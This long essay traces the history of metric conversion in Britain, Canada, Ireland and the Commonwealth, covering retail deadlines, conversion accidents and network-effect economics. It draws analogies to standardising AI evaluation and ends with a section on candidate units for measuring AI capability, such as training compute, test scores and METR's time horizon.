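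Britain gave up early on metric conversion for its roads. The government had planned to convert speed limits in 1973. In December 1970, after the Conservatives had won that year's election, a transport minister told Parliament that the plan had been dropped and that he had no other date in mind, as Ronnie Cohen recounts on Metric Views.

### Carpets at £10 and £12

In 1974 the Metrication Board advised the government that retailing would need legal cut-off dates. Without them, it said, some shops would keep using imperial units, which would deter others from converting. This advice deserves more weight than most explanations of what went wrong in Britain because the Board gave it beforehand. The experience of fabric and carpet shops tested it the next year.

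British carpet retailers began a voluntary change to metric prices in February 1975. A square yard is about 0.836 of a square metre, so a carpet at £10 a square yard costs £11.96 a square metre, or roughly £12. For a living room of 12 square metres, a shop that charges £12 a square metre will bill £144, while a rival that charges £10 a square yard will bill £143.52 for 14.35 square yards. The bills differ by 48 pence, but the ticket prices are £12 and £10, so the shop that kept the old unit looks about a sixth cheaper. To put £10 on its own ticket, the metric shop would have to cut its real price by a sixth.

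Mahavir Tyagi had warned the Indian parliament of this problem in 1960. The Board's report records that some carpet and fabric shops never switched to metric prices. Others switched, claimed that they had lost sales, and went back to imperial prices or showed both.

Campaigners blame a single company. Metric Views' *The white heat cools* (2015), relying on Jim Humble, the Board's last director, says that a major carpet retailer went back to the square yard in 1977 and led the rest of the trade to follow. The article also says that the yard price looked 20% cheaper, but £10 is only about 17% less than £12, although £12 is 20% more than £10. The official account doesn't blame any one company and reports the lost sales as a claim made by shops. Both accounts describe the same mechanism and the same result, the collapse of the voluntary change.

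Some voluntary changes in British shops did succeed. The main tobacco manufacturers moved to metric packs by agreement in 1979. Garages were planning to sell petrol by the litre, partly because many pumps could not handle the price of a gallon at the time. Garages posted half the price instead, which confused customers. Converting a pump to litres also generally cost less than altering it to handle higher prices per gallon.

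Cohen points out that petrol had another advantage. A litre is much smaller than a gallon, so the new price looked lower, with £1.20 a gallon becoming about 26p a litre. The metre and the kilogram are larger than the yard and the pound, so carpets and apples seemed more expensive. A greengrocer could therefore win customers by still pricing by the pound, while a garage could not expect to gain any by keeping the gallon.

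### A cut-off agreed, then withdrawn

In 1976 Parliament gave the government power to set cut-off dates for retail trade, and ministers first used it for packaged foods. Manufacturers agreed a timetable for each product, and an order then made it binding. Some orders, such as those for flour and pasta, set the day when manufacturers had to stop making imperial packs, which let shops sell their remaining stock. Others, including those for sugar, butter and tea, set the last day shops could sell imperial packs.

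By the start of 1980, metric packs made up over 95% of these basic foods by value. In August 1979, when margarine, butter and instant coffee were all changing to metric packs, the Board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which 38 were complaints about metrication. The Price Commission, an official watchdog, found that the change had not raised the prices of the main foods, weight for weight.

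Some packaged food went metric without being forced to by law. For instant coffee and packed potatoes, the orders permitted metric sizes but didn't require them. Coffee changed widely, but potatoes hardly changed. The coffee trade had its own reason to switch, because it had chosen to follow the sizes used on the Continent.

For loose foods, cloth, carpets and hardware, the Board spent 1977 negotiating with retailers and consumer groups. They agreed on programmes that would have made all these sales metric by the end of 1981 if the government made the dates law. Campaigners say retail associations pressed for cut-off dates, but according to the Board, retailers were unenthusiastic about the metric system and would accept a timetable if it bound their competitors too.

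Ministers laid the draft orders before Parliament in March 1978 and withdrew them in May. Roy Hattersley, the minister for prices and consumer protection, explained the decision in a written parliamentary answer on May 16, recorded in Hansard. He still thought that shops should switch entirely to metric units on an orderly timetable. But he was aware of "some apprehension" about legal sanctions against retailers, so the government would drop the compulsory dates for loose goods and hope for a voluntary change on "broadly the same target dates".

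Cohen attributes the retreat to a loss of nerve before an election, and adds that the vast majority of MPs supported the orders, which never came to a vote. GAO attributes it to public opposition. The two explanations are compatible, since a government has most reason to fear public opposition when an election is near. The Board's August 1979 survey found that 46% of people who knew about the change opposed it and 31% supported it. There was also an Anti-Metrication Board in the 1970s, according to *Yardstick 65* (2017), a newsletter from BWMA, a group that defends customary units.

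The opponents had a better case in shops than in factories. Hattersley himself said the main reason for metrication was to help industry rationalise production, and retailers told the Board that they saw no commercial advantage in it. The orders would have required a butcher and a customer who both preferred pounds to give them up largely for the benefit of exporters. The Board could reply that shoppers lose when they cannot compare prices between shops, as had just happened in the carpet trade, and that 84% of the people in its survey expected to cope when they had to. However, that survey result did not show that they wanted the change.

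Hattersley's decision kept the target dates but removed their legal backing. In 1979 the Board asked about a hundred organisations whether they would now convert voluntarily. No organisation of retailers, wholesalers, packers or equipment makers would recommend it. These organisations said that even if every member of a trade association changed, non-members would keep selling in imperial units to gain an advantage. They were still willing to accept a timetable backed by legislation, though some wanted an exemption for the smallest shops. In October the Board reported to the new Conservative government that shops would not convert in the near future without some form of law.

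Sally Oppenheim, the minister for consumer affairs, replied on November 14 that the government had "no plans for further compulsory orders of this type", according to Hansard (1979). She argued that most packaged goods were already metric, so the Board had little left to do. She would let it lapse when its members' terms ended in April 1980. In a Lords debate in January 1980, reported in Hansard's *Metrication government policy*, a critic of the decision listed bodies that had said a purely voluntary retail change would fail, including the Confederation of British Industry, the National Consumer Council and the Women's Institutes.

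GAO had also concluded from all the Commonwealth programmes it studied that a voluntary conversion "must eventually become mandatory" if a country wants to finish it. GAO had no stake in whether Britain converted, but it took much of its information from the metric boards and did not check it in detail, so its agreement with them is weaker support than it looks. The voluntary schemes that broke down in Australian states and British carpet shops are better evidence.

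Money explains little of the difference. Britain's Board cost £8.3 million over its life, or about 15 pence per person. Australia's cost about 43 Australian cents per person, which was more at the exchange rates of the time. Both sums were tiny compared with what firms spent on converting.

Geoffrey Howe, who had been responsible for metrication as consumer affairs minister and was Chancellor of the Exchequer when the Board closed, came to regret the decision. In a foreword that UKMA (2017) has put online, he admits that he "didn't challenge" it and that he avoided the question. Shops lawfully continued to sell loose food by the pound until 2000.

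The retreat was hardest on firms that had relied on the timetable. *Inching Towards the Meter* (UoM History, 2016), from a University of Manchester history blog, describes how carpet manufacturers had converted early and at great cost because they expected everyone else to follow. They then had to pay again to convert back, or lose trade at home to competitors that had never converted.

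## Keeping two systems of measurement side by side

After the British government closed its Metrication Board in 1980, a greengrocer could still price apples by the pound, by the kilogram or by both. Britain reached this compromise by retreating from a firmer plan, but a government might reasonably choose it deliberately. People have less reason to resist if they can keep their old units, and a stallholder can use the same scales until they wear out. Children learn the new units at school while their grandparents keep the old ones, so habits change over a generation or two and nobody has to relearn how to shop. Napoleon's government also hoped to ease the change when it relaxed the French rules in 1812.

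Such a compromise can be a temporary overlap or a dual system with no end date. India, for example, gave its traders an overlap of up to three years. A government that keeps postponing the end of an overlap may end up with a dual system, which is roughly what happened with British price labels.

### Britain and the European deadlines

Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in 1973 and had to follow its rules on units, which the High Court's Queen's Bench Division described in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). A directive of December 1979 listed the metric units that member states had to use but let Britain keep its imperial units temporarily. A 1989 amendment required Britain to stop using most imperial units by the end of 1994, and pounds and ounces for loose goods by the end of 1999. Britain could choose its own end dates for a few uses, including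 pints of draught beer and miles on road signs, but it never set any.

The 1979 directive also let traders show an imperial figure beside the metric one, in characters no larger. This permission was due to expire at the end of 1989, but European governments extended it to 1999 and then to 2009, when they removed the end date. One reason was trade with the United States, which has required both metric and customary units on most consumer packages since 1994. A European ban on customary units would therefore have forced exporters to print separate labels.

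The overlap ended for loose food on January 1, 2000, when British traders became required to weigh and price it in metric units. Some refused. Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer in Sunderland, kept using scales that showed only pounds and ounces, even after an inspector had warned him and obliterated the official stamps on them. In July 2000 a council officer bought 34p worth of bananas from him, and officials seized the scales later that day. In 2001 a court convicted him of having unstamped scales for use in trade.

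Thoburn and four other traders, who became known as the Metric Martyrs, took their cases to the High Court. *A Tale of Two Supremacies, Four Greengrocers, A Fishmonger* (2003) reports that the UK Independence Party backed them. Their lawyer argued that a 1985 Act had allowed trade in either system, and that ministers could not override it with their general power to apply European law. The court rejected this argument in February 2002.

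The five traders could have kept their imperial prices if they had added metric ones. One of them, Peter Collins, was fighting conditions on his street trading licence that would have let him show a price per pound beside the price per kilogram. The compromise evidently didn't satisfy everyone, though five traders are too few to represent the rest. *A very British mess* (UK Metric Association, 2004) blames the resistance on how governments had handled the change. It argues that ministers never explained the policy and used European directives as an excuse, so people came to believe that Brussels had imposed a change that Britain had in fact chosen in 1965.

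Supporters of imperial units also argued on behalf of consumers. The British Weights and Measures Association, in a statement carried by Just Food, said that shoppers who understood metric quantities poorly were easily deceived. Printing an imperial figure beside the metric one partly answers this objection.

### What Britain kept

According to The New European's *Sunak axes plan to return to imperial measures*, Boris Johnson promised that leaving the EU would bring back the "ancient liberty" of selling goods in imperial measures. In summer 2022 his government asked the public whether traders should have more choice. The consumer group Which? opposed letting traders drop the metric figure, because shoppers need a simple way to compare prices.

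The UK government's *Choice on units of measurement* (2023) reports that 81.1% of the 100,938 valid responses favoured the existing law, with metric as the main unit and imperial optional beside it. Another 17.6% wanted metric only, 0.9% were open to more use of imperial units, and 0.4% wanted imperial only. The government left the law unchanged but promised guidance reminding traders that they could display imperial figures too.

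People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, so the result doesn't show that only 1.3% of the public wanted more imperial units. If anything, the wording favoured the imperial side. *Weights and measures* (Humpherson, 2022), a blog post from the UK's statistics regulator, criticised a question that asked whether people would rather buy goods in imperial units or in imperial units with a metric equivalent. The question offered no metric-only answer. But in a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% opposed changing road signs from miles to kilometres and only 22% supported it. Many people in Britain may prefer the unit they already use for each purpose.

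| Use in Britain | Units the law requires or allows in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most goods sold by weight or measure | Metric, with imperial optional beside it |
| Draught beer and cider | Pints only |
| Milk in returnable containers | Pints or metric |
| Precious metals | Troy ounces or metric |
| Road distances and speed limits | Miles, yards and miles per hour only |
| New signs for height and width limits | Both |

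Sellers can choose freely between metric and imperial units only for milk and precious metals. A publican who serves draught beer by the half-litre breaks the law, as does a greengrocer who prices apples only by the pound. In 2025 Parliament passed an Act that stops ministers from restricting the use of the pint for draught beer, cider and milk in returnable containers (law firm Simmons & Simmons' *How does the PRAM Act 2025 impact the Food and Beverages sector?*). Metric Views' *Lib Dems block ability of Minister to allow metric measures* (2025) argues that the Act may also prevent ministers from allowing an optional metric glass, since any metric sales would reduce the use of the pint.

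The rule for ordinary goods is better designed than a free choice between units. If every shop has to show the metric price, adding a lower-looking imperial price gives a shop much less advantage than it gave British carpet shops in the 1970s, and customers who think in pounds and ounces still get a figure they understand. Regulators could similarly require every AI developer to report the result of one common test and let it publish others alongside. But a developer would have to run a second test to get a second result, while a shop can calculate its second price from the first.

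The hope that habits would change with the generations has partly come true. In a 2015 YouGov survey, 75% of people aged 18 to 24 used metric units for cooking, compared with 28% of those over 60. Yet 60% of the younger group didn't know their weight in kilograms, although British schools had taught metric units for decades. The UK Metric Association attributes this to children getting little practice outside the classroom and soon forgetting what they learned. In 1866, Senator Sumner had also hoped that schools would bring about a generational change in America.

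### Canada stops halfway

Metrication began with more political support in Canada than in Britain. In 1970 the Canadian government published a conversion plan that all the parties backed, and in 1971 it set up a Metric Commission with a target date of 1980. By 1975 manufacturers had begun to label packaged goods in metric units, weather forecasters were using Celsius and millimetres, and schools were teaching the metric system. Over the Labor Day weekend of 1977, Canada changed its speed limit signs to kilometres per hour.

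According to the UK Metric Association, the programme lost momentum after the 1979 election. The new government said conversion should be voluntary and did not enforce the 1980 deadline for home furnishings. In 1983 two petrol stations successfully challenged the law requiring them to sell by the litre. The Ontario Court of Appeal later reversed that decision, but the federal government had already decided to suspend enforcement of the metric rules.

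Canada therefore chose not to use its legal victory. By the UK Metric Association's account, the suspension was still in place in 2004, and shops normally displayed imperial prices more prominently than metric ones. The roads stayed metric, but only some industries had converted. Many people used imperial units every day, including younger Canadians who had not formally learned them at school.

The association attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of political commitment. It also mentions Canada's proximity to the United States, which would have made conversion harder even for a determined government. Canadian manufacturers sold to American customers who used inches, and Canadian shoppers saw American packaging and television.

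### Ireland sets a date

Ireland also converted slowly and was subject to the same European directives as Britain, with the same exemptions. Its schools switched to metric textbooks from 1970, and its new distance signs used kilometres from the 1970s, but speed limits stayed in miles per hour. A driver who saw a sign for a town 60 km away and drove at a 60 mph limit would arrive in about 37 minutes, rather than the hour it would take at 60 km/h. The UK Metric Association said in 2004 that the mixture of old and new distance signs had reportedly caused no serious confusion.

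On January 20, 2005, Ireland changed its speed limits to kilometres per hour. New cars sold there since then have shown speed only in kilometres per hour. The government had planned the change for autumn 2004 and expected to spend €8 million on signs and €2 million on publicity. In Britain, which has many more roads, the official estimate for converting signs rose from about £8 million in 1978 to £760 million in 2007. Prices in general rose only about fourfold over that period, though the two estimates may not cover the same work.

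Ireland's experience suggests that a country can leave a mixed system after thirty years if its government sets a date and has the road signs ready, although the Irish still buy draught beer by the pint and their railways still use miles. The UK Metric Association thinks the Irish were also less attached to British units and more open to European influence, so a British government might find the same step harder.

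| Case | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loose food by the pound in Britain | End of 1999 | Temporary overlap, now over |
| Imperial figures beside metric ones in Britain | 1989, then 1999, then 2009 | Permanent |
| Milk by the pint or in metric amounts in Britain | None | Dual system |
| Shop prices in Canada | Deadlines that the government stopped enforcing | Dual system in practice, as of 2004 |
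| Miles on Irish roads | None for decades, then January 2005 for speed limits | Changed over |

### The cost of converting

Running two systems costs money even when nothing goes wrong. In a British survey published in 1980, engineering firms put the cost of marking goods in both systems at about 3% of their domestic sales, or about £52,000 a year for the average firm. The Confederation of British Industry used these figures to press for compulsory metrication, so the firms may have had a reason to give high estimates.

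Converting also gives people another chance to make mistakes. Colin Hunt, one of the five traders in the High Court case, had bought metric scales for his stall in Hackney but still advertised prices per pound, so he had to convert every weight to work out the price. He once asked 80p for 790.5 grams of plantain at 39p a pound, which should have cost 68p. The court saw no reason to doubt that his overcharging came from innocent mistakes. If he had priced by the kilogram, he could have used the reading on his scales directly.

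The same kind of mistake nearly killed 61 passengers and eight crew on July 23, 1983, when Air Canada Flight 143, a Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton, ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet (AOPA's *The Gimli Glider*). The pilots glided to a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

Air Canada's older planes measured fuel in pounds, but its new 767s used kilograms. The fuel gauges on one 767 were not working, so ground staff measured the depth of fuel in the tanks with drip sticks and converted it to 7,682 litres. To convert this to kilograms, they needed to multiply by about 0.80, the mass of a litre of fuel in kilograms. They used 1.77, its mass in pounds, and treated the answer as kilograms.

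| Step | What the staff calculated | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" | 7,682 × 0.803 = 6,169 kg |
| Extra needed to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kg" | 16,131 kg |
| Litres to add | 4,917 | 20,088 |

The plane therefore left with about 10,100 kg of fuel, less than half of what it needed. Staff measured the tanks again during a stop in Ottawa but used the same wrong factor.

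*Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) examined what had gone wrong besides the arithmetic. Its *Recommendations* state that the faulty fuel gauge processor "contributed directly" to the accident, and that Air Canada had since simplified its drip charts because the old ones had required several conversions. The inquiry faulted the airline for not making clear who should calculate the fuel. On older planes the flight engineer did this, but the 767 didn't carry one.

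According to Mad About Planes' blog post *Remembering Air Canada Flight 143 Gimli* (2024), the inquiry also recommended converting all of Air Canada's planes to metric units at once, because a mixed fleet was more dangerous than one that used either system throughout. Air Canada had a mixed fleet because it introduced new planes while still flying the old ones, so even a temporary overlap can be dangerous.

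NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft, on September 23, 1999. During its nine-month flight, it regularly fired small thrusters that nudged it off course. A team in Colorado calculated each push and sent the figures to navigators in California. The Colorado team's software gave the figures in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds, the metric unit the project's specification required. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push listed as 10 was really 44.5 newton-seconds. The navigators underestimated every push by that factor, and the errors accumulated.

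The navigators had meant the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. In the week before it arrived, they realised it might pass at only 150 to 170 km, according to *Mars orbiter failure*. Later calculations put its altitude at about 57 km, below the minimum of about 80 km it needed to survive.

SpaceNews reported that Arthur Stephenson, who chaired the investigation, called the failed conversion the "root cause". His board also listed eight contributing factors, including inconsistent communication and training, and the lack of a complete end-to-end check of the navigation software. Tom Gavin, an administrator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that "a single error like this should not have caused the loss" (*Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*).

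Campaigners for the metric system often cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which shows that a conversion error can get past skilled people and be very expensive, but not how often that happens. Nobody has counted the conversions that engineers and ground crews got right, or the mistakes that were caught in time. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because dramatic accidents become famous and councils prosecute traders who overcharge, not those who undercharge. An organisation that used only one system, with equally weak checks, could still lose an aircraft to a misplaced decimal point. To estimate the extra risk of using two systems, someone would have to compare error rates in similar work done with one system and with two.

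In both accidents, people passed on a number without making sure the recipient knew its unit. The fuel crew's 1.77 was a correct density, and the Colorado team's figures were correct in pound-force seconds. Publishing an AI test score without its settings can lead to the same mistake.

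## Whether legal compulsion explains the difference between countries

Shops in Australia and New Zealand stopped selling loose food by the pound once the law forbade it, while British shops carried on after ministers withdrew a similar rule. The law may explain the difference, but Australia and New Zealand also had smaller economies than Britain, and their governments had planned the change better and supported it more firmly. Economic theory can explain how a legal deadline might have had such an effect, but we have to compare countries and industries to find out whether it did.

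### Why firms wait for each other

*Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) defines a network effect as a benefit that depends on how many people buy compatible products. Units of measurement have a network effect too, because a metric drawing helps a workshop only if its suppliers and customers can use it.

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled a market in which people choose a product before they know how many others will, so they must rely on their expectations. They considered only outcomes in which these expectations prove correct, and found that there can be several, even with the same costs and tastes. If buyers expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it will dominate, but a rival could have won if buyers had expected it to.

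By the same reasoning, two countries with identical shops and shoppers could end up with different units, and a government could change the outcome by changing what people expect. In 1978, GAO warned that conversion in the United States might become inevitable because people thought it was, and called this "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### A worked example

Suppose a firm gains *b* = 10 from being able to deal with all its trading partners in a shared system of measurement. A share *p* of its partners use only metric units, and the rest use only customary ones. Switching to metric costs *c* = 4, and running both systems costs *d* = 2. The firm has three choices:

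- staying with customary units pays *b*(1 − *p*), since it can deal only with partners who haven't switched;
- switching pays *bp* − *c*;
- running both pays *b* − *d*, whatever its partners do.

| Share of partners using only metric units | Stay | Switch | Run both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −4 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 8 |

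If the firm can't run both systems, it should switch only when *p* is above 0.7, so it does better by staying as it is even when 60% of its partners have gone metric. If every firm reasons like this, they can all wait indefinitely for the others to switch.

One remedy is to subsidise switching. If the subsidy halves the cost to 2, the threshold falls to 60%. According to a summary of *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986), competing standards often benefit from a sponsor that accepts early losses in the hope of profiting once its standard has won. Nobody owns the metre, so no company had much reason to sponsor it, but a government could. India's government did so by having mints make reference weights and by paying the states' net costs.

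Another remedy is a credible date. Suppose the firm believes that all its partners will switch if the government keeps to its date, and that none will if the government backs down. The share of partners it expects to switch then equals its confidence in the government. A firm that is 90% confident expects 5 from switching and 1 from staying, so it switches. A firm that is 50% confident expects 1 from switching and 5 from staying, so it stays. The date therefore works only if firms are more than 70% sure that the government will keep to it. When British ministers withdrew their cut-off dates for loose goods in May 1978, they reduced every British shop's confidence at once.

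Few American federal agencies seem to have taken their 1992 deadline seriously. In April 1990, GAO reported that 27 of the 37 agencies it reviewed had done less than a quarter of the necessary work, and that none had set dates for finishing it.

### Why conversion can stop halfway

Running both systems, shown in the last column of the table, beats staying with the old units once more than 20% of partners have gone metric. It always beats switching, which has a maximum payoff of 6. Firms therefore add metric units without giving up the old ones, which is roughly the "dual-system comfort zone" that Carver saw in American industry.

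A firm that is certain everyone else will switch by the target date still gets 8 from running both systems and 6 from switching, so it has no reason to drop the old units. A cut-off date solves this problem by making the old units illegal for the purpose in question. New Zealand set two dates for shops, the first requiring metric units and the second ending the use of any others.

Partners who run both systems also make it easier for a firm to refuse to change. If all of them can still work in inches, the firm can deal with everyone in inches and pay nothing. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) analyses a similar problem with converters, which let users of one technology work with users of another. A two-way converter helps both groups, so each would rather the other paid for it. In Choi's model, if the users of the old technology end up paying,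 they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone. If there are enough of them at the start, the newcomers keep paying for converters even after becoming the majority. Choi also cites a 1992 result by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner that converters can leave users less compatible than they would have been without any.

The example exaggerates how long the halfway stage must last because it treats both costs as one-off costs. In practice, switching is mostly a one-off cost, while running two systems costs money every year. If switching costs 4 and running both systems costs 2 a year, a firm whose partners all accept metric units will save money after two years by dropping the old units. Some firms should therefore leave the halfway stage without a law, although a manager who has to pay the 4 this year may keep delaying the switch.

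A more serious limitation is that the two systems in the example are equally good. Each firm gets 10 before anyone switches and 6 after a compulsory switch, because it has paid to adopt a system that is no better. A deadline can therefore impose a poor standard as effectively as a good one, and a government needs separate evidence that the new standard is worth the cost of changing. Katz and Shapiro likewise found that firms with small networks may favour compatibility even when it costs society more than it is worth.

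Using a common test alongside developers' own tests in AI evaluation would be less of a problem than using two systems of measurement. A developer's own tests may reveal something that the common test misses, so a legislature that required the common test would have no reason to ban the others.

### Other explanations for the record

The example shows that a deadline could have made the difference, but so could several other things. The natural place to look for them is the five English-speaking countries that considered conversion at about the same time. GAO collected the 1975 economic figures and described how firmly each government had committed itself to conversion.

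| Country | Gross national product | Exports as a share of it | Government commitment, according to GAO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $11.6 billion | 19% | Firm | Virtually complete |
| Australia | $89.5 billion | 13% | Firm | Virtually complete |
| Canada | $179.3 billion | 18% | In between | Stopped partway |
| Britain | $214.5 billion | 20% | Weak | Stopped partway |
| United States | $1,594 billion | 7% | None | Mostly customary units |

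Commitment matches the outcomes well, but so does the size of the economy. The two smallest economies finished, the next two stopped partway and the largest barely started. Size might matter because a firm in a large country can find most of its suppliers and customers at home, so it gains less from sharing units with foreigners. A large industrial economy also has more machinery to replace.

Five countries are too few to separate these explanations. A characteristic unrelated to metrication would match the grouping by chance about once in 30 tries, and someone who tested ten would have a nearly 30% chance of finding at least one match. Another weakness is that GAO rated commitment in 1978, when it could already see which programmes were going well.

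India had more people than the United States and still converted its trade within a few years, so a large population does not make conversion impossible. But India had much less industry at the time, so the size of the economy could still explain the difference.

Foreign trade explains why these countries considered converting better than it explains which of them finished. GAO concluded that the four Commonwealth countries began mainly because of international trade. Britain's decision started a chain reaction, in which each country believed the others would convert. But Britain exported the largest share of its output and stopped partway, while Australia exported the smallest share of the four and finished. Who a country trades with may matter more. Some Canadian industries were waiting for the United States to convert, and Australian industries had no such neighbour.

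GAO also noted that the English-speaking countries held out so long partly because they already had uniform systems and traded mostly with one another. France, Mexico and India had no single national system before they adopted the metric system. This probably explains much of the difference in when countries adopted it. It can't explain why Australia finished converting and Britain didn't, because both started with imperial units.

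A revolution or independence may give a government a chance to replace old measures, as in France. But in 1795 and 1796, soon after American independence, Congress rejected a French suggestion that the United States adopt the metric system. Mexico's revolution of 1910 interrupted metrication, and Australia and New Zealand completed theirs without upheaval.

Decimal money might also make people readier for decimal measures, but it is evidently not enough. India introduced decimal coins shortly before metric weights, and Australia and New Zealand changed their currencies in 1966 and 1967, a few years before they began converting their measures. But the United States had decimal money from its early years, and Canada from the 1850s. The recent experience of a successful national change may have helped Australia and New Zealand more than the coins did.

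The strength of the state is a better supported explanation. Vera calls nation-states the single most important factor in the spread of the metric system, because they enforced the units and gave people the means to learn them, though he says he did not set out to analyse causal regularities in history. In Mexico, a second, similar law succeeded under a stronger administration, which supports his view. But a weak state can't explain what happened in Britain, where the government had just converted most packaged foods to metric units by legal order.

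### Which comparisons are fair?

Campaigners often compare Australia with Britain. The UK Metric Association's *Comparison with Australia* contrasts Australia's conversion, which was largely complete after 11 years, with Britain's, which is still unfinished after 60. The two countries had the same units and similar parliaments, decided to convert within five years of each other, and set up metrication boards that had no power to compel anyone. But Britain had four times as many people, its board started late and lacked Australia's network of small committees, and its government never promised to make metric the sole system. Any of these differences could have slowed Britain down, so the comparison is better evidence for the Australian approach as a whole than for deadlines in particular.

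Australia and Canada were more alike in how they organised the change. Both were federations that decided to convert in 1970, set a target of 1980 and gave the detailed planning to layers of committees. Canada then stopped enforcing its rules for shops. The comparison is not strong evidence for deadlines, because the rules may not have been the only important difference. Canada's closeness to the United States may have both discouraged firms from converting and persuaded the government to stop enforcing the deadline.

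Other pairs of countries are less useful. The United States and Mexico, which Vera compares, differed in wealth, industry, literacy and the measures they started with. India and Britain differed in most of the same ways.

New Zealand and Britain are the best comparison for shops. In both countries, retail organisations were willing to accept a timetable if it also bound their competitors. New Zealand's first compulsory date fell a month before British ministers withdrew their draft orders. Most New Zealand shops had converted by June 1979, while British shops could keep selling by the pound until 2000.

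How much the comparison between Britain and New Zealand proves depends on why the British ministers retreated. If they retreated because an election was near, their decision had little to do with how ready the shops were, and the comparison is close to an experiment. If they retreated because the public opposed metrication, that opposition could also have kept shops from changing. New Zealand was also better prepared, since it had already converted its roads and many of its shops had changed voluntarily.

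The American drinks industry offers a comparison within one country. Wine and spirits producers had legal deadlines for switching to metric bottles and converted, while beer and milk producers had none and did not. But the deadlines applied to industries that could convert cheaply. One distiller put the cost of converting at $1.5 million, less than 0.5% of its annual sales, while a brewing company expected to spend that much on each of its canning lines. The distillers' trade association had also asked for metric sizes itself, partly to get rid of the half-gallon bottle, which cost more to produce than two quarts even though customers expected to pay less for it.

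The order in which distillers changed their bottles is better evidence. GAO followed 47 products sold in half-gallon bottles in northern California and a Maryland county. By the end of January 1978, almost two years before the deadline, distillers had moved 45 of them to a smaller, 1.75-litre bottle. In the same sample, they had not replaced any quarts with litres. A litre is about 6% larger than a quart, so it would need a higher price and look expensive beside a competitor's quart. Officials at one company told GAO that the industry would leave this change until late in the conversion period.

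The same companies, in the same country and with the same deadline, moved early when a metric bottle helped them and waited when it would make them look expensive. British carpet shops were reluctant to price by the square metre for the same reason. A deadline seems to matter most where moving first would put a company at a disadvantage.

### How strong is the case for deadlines?

The evidence that legal compulsion mattered is fairly strong for shops that compete on visible prices. Voluntary schemes failed in both Australia and Britain, and Australian shops changed once the law required it. The main doubt about Australia is that shoppers had also had several more years to get used to metric units by the time of the bans, so the bans may explain only part of the change.

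Large manufacturers often needed no deadline to go metric. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for products to become compatible: users choose separately, an industry negotiates a standard, everyone follows a leader, or people use converters or more than one system. General Motors could lead because its suppliers wanted its business, whereas no greengrocer had that influence over other greengrocers.

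The evidence that deadlines explain the difference between countries is weak, because the governments that set firm dates also planned more carefully and had smaller economies to convert. The Mexican law of 1857 and the American agencies' 1992 deadline show that a date can achieve very little by itself. The record supports the narrower conclusion that a cut-off date helps when competitors are waiting for each other, the new equipment is available, and people believe the government will keep to the date.

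Archives may hold better evidence. GAO noted that Australian states changed their laws at different times, and inspectors' records might show when shops in each state converted their scales. If shops converted shortly before their own state's cut-off date, the dates probably caused the change, but if shops in every state converted at about the same time, schooling or metric packaging would be a better explanation. India also introduced compulsion area by area, although it started with large cities and other places that may have been easier to convert. In Britain, scale makers' order books could show whether demand for metric scales fell after May 1978.

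Historians would also need a fuller list of failures. Vera's list gives the date of each law but not when traders began to obey it, and nobody can say how often deadlines work without knowing both.

Staggered dates for AI rules in different American states won't provide the same kind of test, because the same few developers operate in all of them. A legislature could instead stagger a rule by subject, for example by requiring a common reporting format for tests of hacking ability a year before requiring one for tests of biological risk. The second deadline would have been unnecessary if developers adopted the format for both at once, but if they waited until the second year to use it for biological risk, that would be some evidence that they needed the deadline.

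## Whether AI capability can have a common unit

The drafters of metrication laws already had the metre. A legislature that wanted to limit an AI system's hacking ability, or just make developers report it on the same scale, would first have to choose a scale. At least five are available, and they differ in what fixes the size of the unit and in how closely the unit tracks what people want to know.

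### Operations and percentages

Training compute is the easiest unit to define. A rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Legislators already use training compute for their thresholds, although it covers only what went into a model. It leaves out data quality, the engineers' skill and the computation a model uses while answering. Outsiders often lack the data to calculate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that data on training compute are much scarcer for recent closed models. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that ordinary metrology may suit signals from hardware,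 while behaviour such as scheming needs methods closer to those of psychology.

The percentage of correct answers at least measures what a model does, but the scoring rule can change which of two models ranks first as well as how high each one scores. Suppose each question on a chemistry test has three correct options to tick. Model A always ticks two of the three and nothing else, while model B gets 60% of the questions perfect and ticks only wrong options on the rest. A leads by 67% to 60% if each correct option earns credit, but trails by 0% to 60% if only perfect answers count. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) report in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* that the ranking of eight models on their own benchmark, ChemBench, changed with the scoring rule.

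Equal gains in a percentage score aren't equal gains in ability. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes more than nine tenths.

Alampara and colleagues also point out that a test set both defines the quantity and measures it. Length, by contrast, is defined independently of any particular ruler. Their example is the band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. Researchers often test models against calculated band gaps, which are systematically too low. A model can match those values closely and earn a high score, yet be wrong about real materials.

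### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI models in units of human working time. They work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and they measure a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

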